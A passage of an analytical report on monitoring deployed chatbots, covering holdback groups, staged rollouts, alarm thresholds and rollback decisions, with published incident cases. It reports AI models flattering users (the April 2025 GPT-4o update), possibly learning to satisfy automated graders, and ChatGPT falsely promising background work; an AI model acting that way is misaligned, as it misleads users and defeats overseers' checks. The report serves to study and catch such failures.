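Z₁ is the version a person had in the first period, Z₂ the version in the second, and so on. People in the holdback have the old version in every period, while everyone else starts with the original release and then gets its updates. The comparison therefore measures the effect of the whole sequence of versions, which may differ from the effect of any single one.

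Suppose a company releases a model in January that raises a failure rate by 50%, and an update at the end of March brings the rate back to its original level. A comparison from January to June will show an average rise of 25%, while a comparison in June alone will show no rise. Neither comparison measures the six-month effect of the January model, because nobody used that model for six months. If the January model made some people dependent on the chatbot, it may still cause them problems in June, even though the update replaced it in March.

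The old version is also hard to keep fixed. Spotify says some infrastructure changes can't be withheld from anyone, and advises companies to record these changes and mention them when reporting results. Sigerson and colleagues say an algorithm that learns from users' data will change even if nobody is working on it.

A language model in a holdback can also become out of date. If its training data end in January, by December it has no information about the year's events unless it can look them up. People may rate it lower for this reason alone, and the company could mistake the difference for better judgement or kindness in the new model.

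### When the company tires of the upkeep

LinkedIn's report that it learned nothing from most of its long holdbacks is the best-known evidence that they can be a waste of effort. But Xu and colleagues don't give a count or describe individual cases in the report. They advise starting with a clear question, which suggests that they blame poor planning more than decay, since a team without a clear question would learn little even from a group that hadn't decayed.

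Xu and colleagues point out that keeping any experiment running also takes staff time and adds load to the experimentation system. They found that running a test for longer than a week added little precision for almost all of LinkedIn's metrics. The main benefit of keeping a holdback for six months is therefore the chance to detect slow effects, and a company that doesn't expect any should probably end the holdback.

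Much of the work of maintaining a holdback is in the code. Companies usually control who gets a change with a feature flag, a switch that they can set differently for different users. Datadog says that flags from completed experiments have to stay in place until the holdout ends. In *Understanding the Cost of Long-Term Holdbacks*, O'Reilly warns that teams can easily make mistakes when they maintain several versions of their code, but still considers long experiments worthwhile. Martini (2023) writes in *Holdouts* that many organisations lack the scale and maturity to benefit from a holdout. Martini's and Datadog's accounts both come from companies that sell experimentation software, but the workshop participants, most of whom work for the platforms, also described a high engineering burden.

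A cumulative holdback also depends on every team excluding the people in the holdback from each new test. Spotify says the most common source of corruption is experiments that skip this exclusion, by accident or on purpose. It doesn't say how often this happens, but even careful teams will probably forget the exclusion at some point. If a company runs 40 experiments in a quarter and each has a 2% chance of skipping the exclusion, there is a 55% chance that at least one will skip it.

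Companies can prevent this by making the exclusion automatic, which Spotify's software allows. But a team then can't easily make an exception for a good reason, such as an urgent safety fix, so the company needs a separate, documented way to send such fixes to the holdback.

Teams tend to end experiments early when the effects are very large, so the holdbacks that survive are not a random sample and will mostly show modest effects. Sigerson and colleagues suspect that expert judgement also influences which ones continue. This selection may partly explain why Bing's long-term experiments showed so little change, and it makes them weak evidence that slow harms are small.

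### What a company can do about it

The easiest check is to compare group sizes throughout the test. Kohavi gives the example of an experiment that should have split users equally but had 821,588 in one group and 815,482 in the other. Although the difference is small, chance would produce one this large less than once in 500,000 tests, so something was wrong. Microsoft found imbalances like this every week.

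In *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation*, Wong, Nettiksimmons and colleagues (2022) recommend checking group sizes at several stages. For a chatbot holdback, the company could count the accounts it assigned to each group, the accounts that received the right model, and the accounts still active. A mismatch in either of the first two counts suggests a fault. A mismatch among active accounts may instead mean that one model is driving people away.

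These counts take almost no effort, but a company that checks them every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year. A stricter threshold, such as 1 in 1,000, would avoid most of them. The check can also miss a serious bias. *The Online Laboratory* (2010) points out that different kinds of people may leave the two groups in equal numbers. The company should therefore compare the remaining members of the two groups on what it knew about them before the release, such as how often they used the chatbot and whether they had ever mentioned self-harm.

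A stronger protection is intention-to-treat analysis, which counts everyone as part of the group the company first assigned them to, whatever they did afterwards. Wong and colleagues give the example of an online store that adds a video to a product page. Phones in the treatment group have to download a configuration file to show the video, and the download sometimes fails, perhaps because of a weak connection. People with weak connections may also buy less. If the store dropped them from the treatment group only, that group would look better even if the video had no effect.

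Similarly, a company shouldn't drop the 20% of a holdback who found another route to the new model, because they are probably its keenest users. Keeping them makes the comparison fair but dilutes the measured effect. The company can divide that effect by 0.8 to estimate the effect on people who kept to their assigned model, assuming the assignment itself had no other effect. This corrects the size of the estimate but doesn't make the effect easier to detect, because the confidence interval widens in the same proportion.

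People who have left are harder to include because they have no new conversations to grade. The company can use outcomes that it knows for everyone, such as the number of days each person used the chatbot, which is zero for someone who has left. It can also survey former users, though few may reply. If none do, it can still calculate a range for the holdback's average rating. In the example with the unhappy users, 5 of every 100 people have left, and their ratings could be anything from 0 to 10, so the holdback's true average must lie between 7.3 and 7.8. The new model's average of 7.6 falls inside that range, so the company can't tell which model people prefer.

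Another option is to compare the old holdback with a fresh one. The company moves a random sample of the new model's users back to the old model and compares them with the people who never left it. Both groups now use the same model, so any difference that lasts must come from what happened to them earlier, as in the advertising experiments of Hohnhold and colleagues.

However, the difference could arise because the new model changed people's habits or because the old holdback lost some of its members. The company can tell these explanations apart only if it has kept track of everyone it originally assigned. It also has to take a model away from people who have grown used to it and give them a few weeks to adjust. This could distress people who are attached to a chatbot, so it seems hard to justify except for a small group and an important question.

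A fixed end date limits the upkeep and the time people have to leave or switch. Setting the date requires the company to decide in advance how long the effect should take to appear, and it will miss a slower effect. The date should allow time for the final analysis, which adds 30 days in Spotify's example.

Rotation replaces the members of the holdback at regular intervals, before too many have left or switched. Dmitriev reports that Bing kept 10% of its users in a general holdout and changed the group once a year, while Spotify describes choosing a new group every quarter. Rotation also improves precision because, as Li and Yu found at YouTube, adding new people provides more information than observing the same people for longer.

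The main drawback is that nobody stays in the group long enough to reveal a very slow effect. The table shows how much of an effect would be present when each person leaves the group. It uses the earlier formula, in which the gap to the final effect halves at regular intervals.

| Half-life of the effect | New group every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 88% | 98% | almost 100% |
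| 3 months | 50% | 75% | 94% |
| 6 months | 29% | 50% | 75% |

A quarterly rotation is long enough to detect a change in habits that takes a month or two, but it would miss most of a dependence that builds up over a year. Rotation also works better for a cumulative holdback than for a holdback from a single model, because new members stay on the version they already have while everyone else moves to newer ones. In a single-model holdback, new members would have to go back to the old model, with all the disadvantages of a fresh comparison group.

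A company could compromise by rotating half of the group and keeping the other half for the full term. In a million-person holdback with a failure that affects 1 in 10,000 users a month, the permanent half would average 50 failures a month instead of 100. The smallest rise the company could detect in one month would increase from about 28% to 40%. That loss of sensitivity seems reasonable if the company uses the rotating half to check whether the permanent half has become unusual.

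## Catching failures after full release

A holdback group can only reveal differences in the outcomes a company measures. Many failures come to light when people complain about a version that everyone already has. In three cases between April 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI or Anthropic released something faulty that had passed its tests, and later published an account of what went wrong.

### OpenAI's flattering update, April 2025

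OpenAI's tests favoured the GPT-4o update it released in April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in The New York Times that users in the A/B test preferred the responses of the winning version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day. OpenAI said the offline evaluations generally looked good too.

None of these tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time, and Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022, but OpenAI's release process did not yet include one. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating to judge the A/B test. A model trained to win users' approval will tend to do well in such a test even if it has other faults.

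Before the release, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH felt off. Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, while three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users who had tried it liked it.

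The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained about the model's flattery right away, and by Sunday OpenAI agreed with them. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback from HH fixed only part of the problem. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was also sycophantic. An A/B test of HH against GG could have measured only the sycophancy that HH added.

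In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That may be true of the training, but a longer A/B test that still counted only ratings and return visits would probably not have helped. Users recognised the flattery almost at once. An automated grader that counted flattering responses could have found it on the first day of the test.

### Claude's server bugs, August and September 2025

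In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began reporting worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

On August 5, the first bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs, where the answers were worse. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the bug far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The other two bugs began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other sometimes made a model discard the most probable next word.

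Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, and engineers had done spot checks and released changes to a small "canary" group first. The evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. The word-discarding bug was also erratic. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning debugging tools on or off could make the bug appear or disappear.

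Users noticed the problems first, but Anthropic found their early reports hard to distinguish from the usual complaints and did not open an investigation until late August. When complaints jumped on August 29, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change, which had seemed harmless. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

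A failure can look small when counted by requests and larger when counted by users. *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes an earlier status notice from Anthropic, which described the Sonnet 4 bug as affecting "a small percentage" of requests. Yet about 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some had many, because follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first.

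### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

The next spring, people complained about Claude Code for about six weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three separate changes:

- From March 4 to April 7, Claude Code used medium reasoning effort by default instead of high, to shorten long waits.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug made the model lose its earlier reasoning. Anthropic had meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after more than an hour. The bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model became forgetful and repetitive.
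- From April 16 to April 20, a new instruction told the model to keep its messages short, which made its code worse.

Anthropic had tested all three changes. It knew that medium effort gave slightly worse results and thought the shorter waits were worth it, but users disagreed. The memory bug got through human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The brevity instruction passed weeks of internal testing, and Anthropic found a 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation.

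The tests had missed the conditions customers worked in. Many employees used a different build of Claude Code from the public one. A separate display change happened to suppress the memory bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers couldn't reproduce it even on the public build.

Since the three changes affected different people at different times, the complaints didn't point to any single cause. Anthropic began looking into them in early March and at first couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Some users did their own analysis. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 session files, which found that Claude had become more likely to start editing straight away instead of researching the problem first. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms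 match.

### Four ways to miss a failure

A company can miss a failure because it is rare, slow to appear, unmeasured or hidden in an average. Each cause has a different remedy, so it helps to identify the cause before paying for a bigger test.

Rare failures take more observations to detect and slow ones take more time, but neither helps with a failure that nobody is measuring, even if it is common and immediate. The clearest example is the flattery of April 2025, when a larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked HH.

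A failure can be serious for some users or in some conditions but barely change the overall figure. Suppose that 5% of a model's responses are normally poor, but that 50% are poor on a set of faulty servers handling 0.8% of requests (the shares of poor responses are invented). The overall share of poor responses rises only from 5% to 5.36%, and a test would need about 60,000 independent responses per group to detect that rise. Twenty responses from the faulty servers and twenty from the others would usually be enough to detect the difference between them, but someone would have to think of comparing those servers.

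One failure can belong to several of these categories. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their answers. The word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1, but a single goblin in an answer was harmless, so the increase did not seem alarming at first. The problem grew over several releases (slow), no evaluation counted mentions of creatures (unmeasured), and it was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality (averaged away). That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. Users and employees were the first to notice the pattern, which OpenAI eventually traced to a reward used in training the Nerdy personality.

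None of the three main cases primarily involved a rare failure or a slow effect on people. This is weak evidence about how common such failures are, because a company can publish a postmortem only of a failure that somebody noticed. If a model made one user in 100,000 more isolated over a year, the company would not receive many complaints and probably would not publish a postmortem.

### How to monitor a released model

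No single method covers all four kinds of miss, so a company needs several.

| Method | What it is best at catching |
|---|---|
| Staged rollout with waiting periods | Rare failures, and slow ones that appear during the waits |
| Repeated grading of random live samples | Slow changes in known failures, and averaged-away failures if the company breaks down the results |
| Fixed test prompts on the live system | Faults in particular servers or software versions, and gradual decline |
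| Short tests that return some users to the old version | Gradual decline in the product since release |
| Analysis of users' replies | Unmeasured failures |
| User reports | Unmeasured, rare and averaged-away failures that users can recognise |

In a staged rollout, the company gives the new version to 1% of users, then perhaps 10%, 50% and everyone, waiting between steps. Suppose a serious failure affects one user in a million each week, and the chatbot has 100 million users. In a week at 1%, there is a 63% chance of at least one case, and a week at 10% should produce about ten. If someone recognises these cases, the company can stop the rollout after about 11, whereas releasing to everyone at once would lead to about 100 in the first week.

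In a gradual rollout, the pauses between steps matter as much as the steps. OpenAI completed the GPT-4o rollout in about a day and recognised the problem two days later. If it had paused at 10% of users over the weekend, most of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would never have received the update. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and waiting periods (which it calls soak periods) for any change that might make Claude Code less capable.

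Each step should use a random sample of users, so that the company can compare them with everyone still on the old version. Developers often choose the first users in other ways. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that the model would go first to a limited set of organisations, then to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Such organisations may be good at finding faults in professional work, but they will provide little evidence about how a model treats a lonely teenager.

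A staged rollout also can't catch a fault that becomes serious later. The bug that misrouted Claude requests affected 0.8% of them for more than three weeks before an unrelated change made it 20 times as common. Changes to traffic, prompts and default settings therefore need their own rollouts, even when the model stays the same.

**Repeated grading of live samples.** Every day, the company draws a random sample of conversations and runs the same automated graders on it. It should also regrade a fixed set of old conversations, because a change in the grader can look like a change in the model. If a model has learned to produce what the graders rate highly, the count of failures will be too low. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of OpenAI's model, is very good at this. This is one commentator's impression,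 but it is a good reason to have people read some of the sample too, including conversations that the grader passed.

A failure that affects only some requests can disappear in an overall count, so the company has to break the results down by server, software version, language and settings. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this when users complained about Codex, its programming agent, in autumn 2025. Neither the main product metrics nor the team's own use showed anything wrong. The team trained models that used details of each request, including the hardware, software version and time of day, to predict whether the user would come back. Direct tests had found slightly worse performance on some older hardware, and this analysis gave that finding some support. OpenAI removed that hardware.

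The team found no single large cause. One bug, which made the model switch languages mid-sentence, affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Some of the decline may have come from changes in how people used Codex. A growing share of sessions used compaction, which replaces a conversation with a summary when it nearly reaches the model's length limit. Results got worse with each compaction in a session. An A/B test of compaction in its first week would probably have understated the problem, because fewer sessions used it then.

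A company can run a fixed set of test prompts every day, so that changes in what users ask don't affect the results. The prompts have to go through the same servers and software as customers' requests. After its 2025 bugs, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI moved all its employees to the setup that customers had.

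Fixed tasks are a slow way to detect small declines. An outside tracker runs 50 programming tasks through Claude Code each day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that the pass rate has to change by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant in one day's results, 4.8 points in a week's results (350 tasks), and 2.3 points over 1,400 tasks. If the brevity instruction lowered the pass rate by 3 points, the tracker would have needed most of a month to show it, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. A developer could run far more tasks. But running more tasks would not reveal the memory bug if every task started in a fresh session, because the bug appeared only after an hour's break.

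**Returning some users to the old version.** After the full release, the company runs an A/B test in reverse. It picks two random groups of users, moves one back to the old version for a week or two, and leaves the other on the current one. With 100,000 users per group, the test could detect a difference of about 0.18 percentage points in an outcome that affects 2% of users.

Such a test measures the combined effect of everything that has changed since the old version, including changes that looked harmless separately. It also helps when complaints are ambiguous. In mid-March 2026, Anthropic could have returned a random sample of Claude Code users to high reasoning effort and learned within days whether they were more satisfied. Nobody has to go without the new version for months, as a holdback group does. However, the test will underestimate slow effects on people, because they keep habits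 they formed on the new version. If someone has become dependent on the new model over six months, a week on the old one won't undo that. The test also requires a working copy of the old version.

**Analysing users' replies.** Graders count failures that someone has already defined. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI looks for others by starting from the user's reaction:

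1. A reasoning model reads past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow it, and picks out those in which the user's mood gets worse.
2. It works out whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain this, and quotes the evidence.
3. It rates the severity from 0 to 7.
4. It groups similar problems, so that staff can see patterns.

In one case, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data. The macro deleted entire rows, and the user came back to say that all their data was gone. A grader that saw only ChatGPT's response could easily have passed it. In another case, ChatGPT kept promising to work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours. Replay would be poorly suited to finding either failure because it stops after one response.

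Sheahan reports that conversations in which the mood worsens are about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's published rules for its models. This signal is fairly weak by itself. If the mood worsens in 5% of conversations, those conversations would contain only about 10% of the violations. The method seems more useful for discovering new types of failure than for estimating how common they are. Once staff know what to look for, they can write a grader and count cases in a random sample.

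The method works badly for failures that people enjoy, because it starts by looking for users whose mood has worsened. Someone who hears that their business idea is brilliant will probably cheer up. Sheahan says the graders also found some problems that users seemed unable to perceive, but the search in those cases still began with a user whose mood had worsened.

**User reports.** Users found the problem in all three main cases, and their reports can cover situations that no tester thought of. The reports are much more useful if the company can connect each one to a server and version. Tibo says an improved feedback command let engineers trace a bad conversation to the hardware that produced it, and that the team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

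User reports are a poor way to find harms that users don't recognise. In March 2025, a month before the HH update, OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe this as one of the first signs of trouble, but the senders weren't complaining. At the time, OpenAI wasn't searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. Users can also miss problems in automated work. A programmer quoted by InfoQ points out that when nobody is watching an agent, a drop in quality may go unnoticed until three tasks later.

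### Choosing an alarm threshold

A company that grades live conversations every day has to decide how many flagged failures should trigger an investigation. Suppose it grades the same number of conversations each day and normally flags about 10. If the cases are independent, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution and will reach 20 or more on 0.35% of days. A threshold of 20 would therefore cause a false alarm about once every 290 days.

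This alarm is good at catching a sudden doubling of the rate. The average becomes 20, and the alarm has a 53% chance of sounding on the first day and about a 90% chance of sounding within three days.

The alarm works less well when the grader is imprecise. In the earlier example, where only 39% of flags were correct, total flags rose by 39% when real failures doubled. Here, that would mean about 14 flags a day instead of 10, and the alarm would sound on only about 7% of days. The company would wait two weeks on average to learn that the failure rate had doubled.

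Adding up the flags over a week makes smaller rises easier to detect. The normal weekly total is 70, and an alarm set at 88 would go off falsely about once in 47 weeks. It would catch the rise to 14 a day more than 80% of the time after one full week. The company can use the daily alarm for sudden jumps and the weekly one for smaller rises, if it accepts the false alarms from each.

Tracking more types of failure produces more false alarms. If a company tracked 20 independent types, each averaging 10 flags a day, and set an alarm for each type at 20 flags a day, it would get a false alarm about every two weeks. Raising the threshold to 24 would cut false alarms to less than one a year, but the chance of catching a doubling in one type's flags on the first day would fall from 53% to 21%.

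It's better to keep the lower threshold and respond to an alarm by grading more conversations from the same day. A second sample five times as large should contain about 50 flags if nothing has changed and about 100 if the rate has doubled. The larger sample settles most alarms within hours, and the lower threshold keeps the first check sensitive.

Rare failures are much harder to monitor. If the company normally finds one failure every ten days, it takes 100 days to collect the 10 cases that the daily alarm relied on. An alarm set at 20 cases in 100 days would have only about a 53% chance of catching a doubling of the failure rate. Grading ten times as many conversations would cut the 100 days to ten, if there are that many to grade. Otherwise, the company should read each case as it arrives instead of waiting for a trend.

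### Why a comparison group still helps

These thresholds work only if the normal rate stays at 10 a day, but it will change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as students returning from holiday, a disaster in the news, or a new app bringing in younger users. OpenAI's replay research found that most failure rates varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. If the normal rate drifts from 10 to 15 a day, an alarm set at 20 will go off falsely about once every eight days.

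Dividing the count by the number of conversations corrects for growth in traffic, but not for changes in what people talk about. *Harness regressions are not model regressions*, a developer's blog post, gives an example from a system of coding agents. Average quality fell by 0.067 because the agents were doing more short monitoring jobs, which tend to get lower grades, and fewer long programming jobs. The drop was 5.4 standard errors from zero, which would normally be overwhelming evidence of a fault, but it disappeared when the developer compared each type of work separately.

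That fix works only if the company knows which categories matter. The company doesn't need to know this if it has a random comparison group on the old version, because holidays and news affect both groups alike. If flags rise from 10 to 20 a day in both groups, the new model probably isn't the cause. The comparison group could be users still waiting in a staged rollout, a holdback group, or users the company has returned to the old version.

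The comparison takes more data. If the company knew the normal rate exactly, it would have 80% power to detect a doubling after a period in which it would normally expect about 10 failures. With a comparison group of equal size, that number rises to about 24, because both counts vary by chance. At a normal rate of 10 failures a day, the company would wait more than two days instead of one. The extra day or two seems well worth it for most failures, since an alarm based on an outdated normal rate can be wrong for months.

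A comparison group won't reveal a fault that affects both versions equally. The server bug that produced stray characters in August 2025 affected Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, so anyone comparing two of those models might have seen no difference. Fixed test prompts are better for catching such faults, because the company can compare today's results with last month's.

### When to roll back on reports alone

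Sometimes users report a serious problem before the company has any statistical evidence of it. The company then has to weigh the harm of an unnecessary rollback against the harm of waiting. Suppose that leaving a faulty version in place for another week would do 20 times as much damage as withdrawing a good one for a week. Rolling back is then the better choice if the chance that the version is at fault is above 1 in 21, or about 5%, so it would be a mistake to wait until the company is 95% sure.

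In 2025, Anthropic rolled back a change to Sonnet 4 as a precaution, without proof that it was causing failures there. Its engineers had confirmed the word-discarding bug in Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4. The decision was easy because the change was technical and users wouldn't miss it. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI made a broader promise to block launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. It would be odd to require stronger proof for a rollback than for blocking a launch, since more people are exposed after release.

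The number of complaints is a poor guide to how likely a fault is. A few detailed reports from unconnected people who describe the same new behaviour soon after a release are better evidence of a fault than thousands of people saying that a model feels worse. Many of those thousands may have read the same post. The company should check whether the reported behaviour occurs in conversations from before the release.

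People also complain about changes that make a model safer. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, some users said the new model was colder and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts considered GPT-5 safer, and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems. A rollback based on the volume of complaints would have returned vulnerable people to the more flattering model.

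Other complaints are about a model's character, not a fault that calls for a rollback. According to Mowshowitz, feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 was mostly negative, largely because the model was poor at working out what people wanted. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with". A company can reasonably leave such a model available and improve the next one, particularly if users can choose a different one in the meantime.

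Reports that a model has declined since its release are the hardest to judge. In *GPT 5.5 seems to be degraded*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user wrote that GPT-5.5 was extraordinarily impressive in its first days and then got worse. This could be a novelty effect, but a later reply said that OpenAI had released a fix, so a company that dismissed all such reports as novelty effects would sometimes be wrong.

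If the reports describe something dangerous, the company should roll back for everyone and investigate afterwards, provided the old version doesn't have the same problem. In less urgent cases it can roll back for a random half of users. This halves the number of people exposed if the reports are right, and within days it gives the company a large comparison that shows whether the new version caused the problem.
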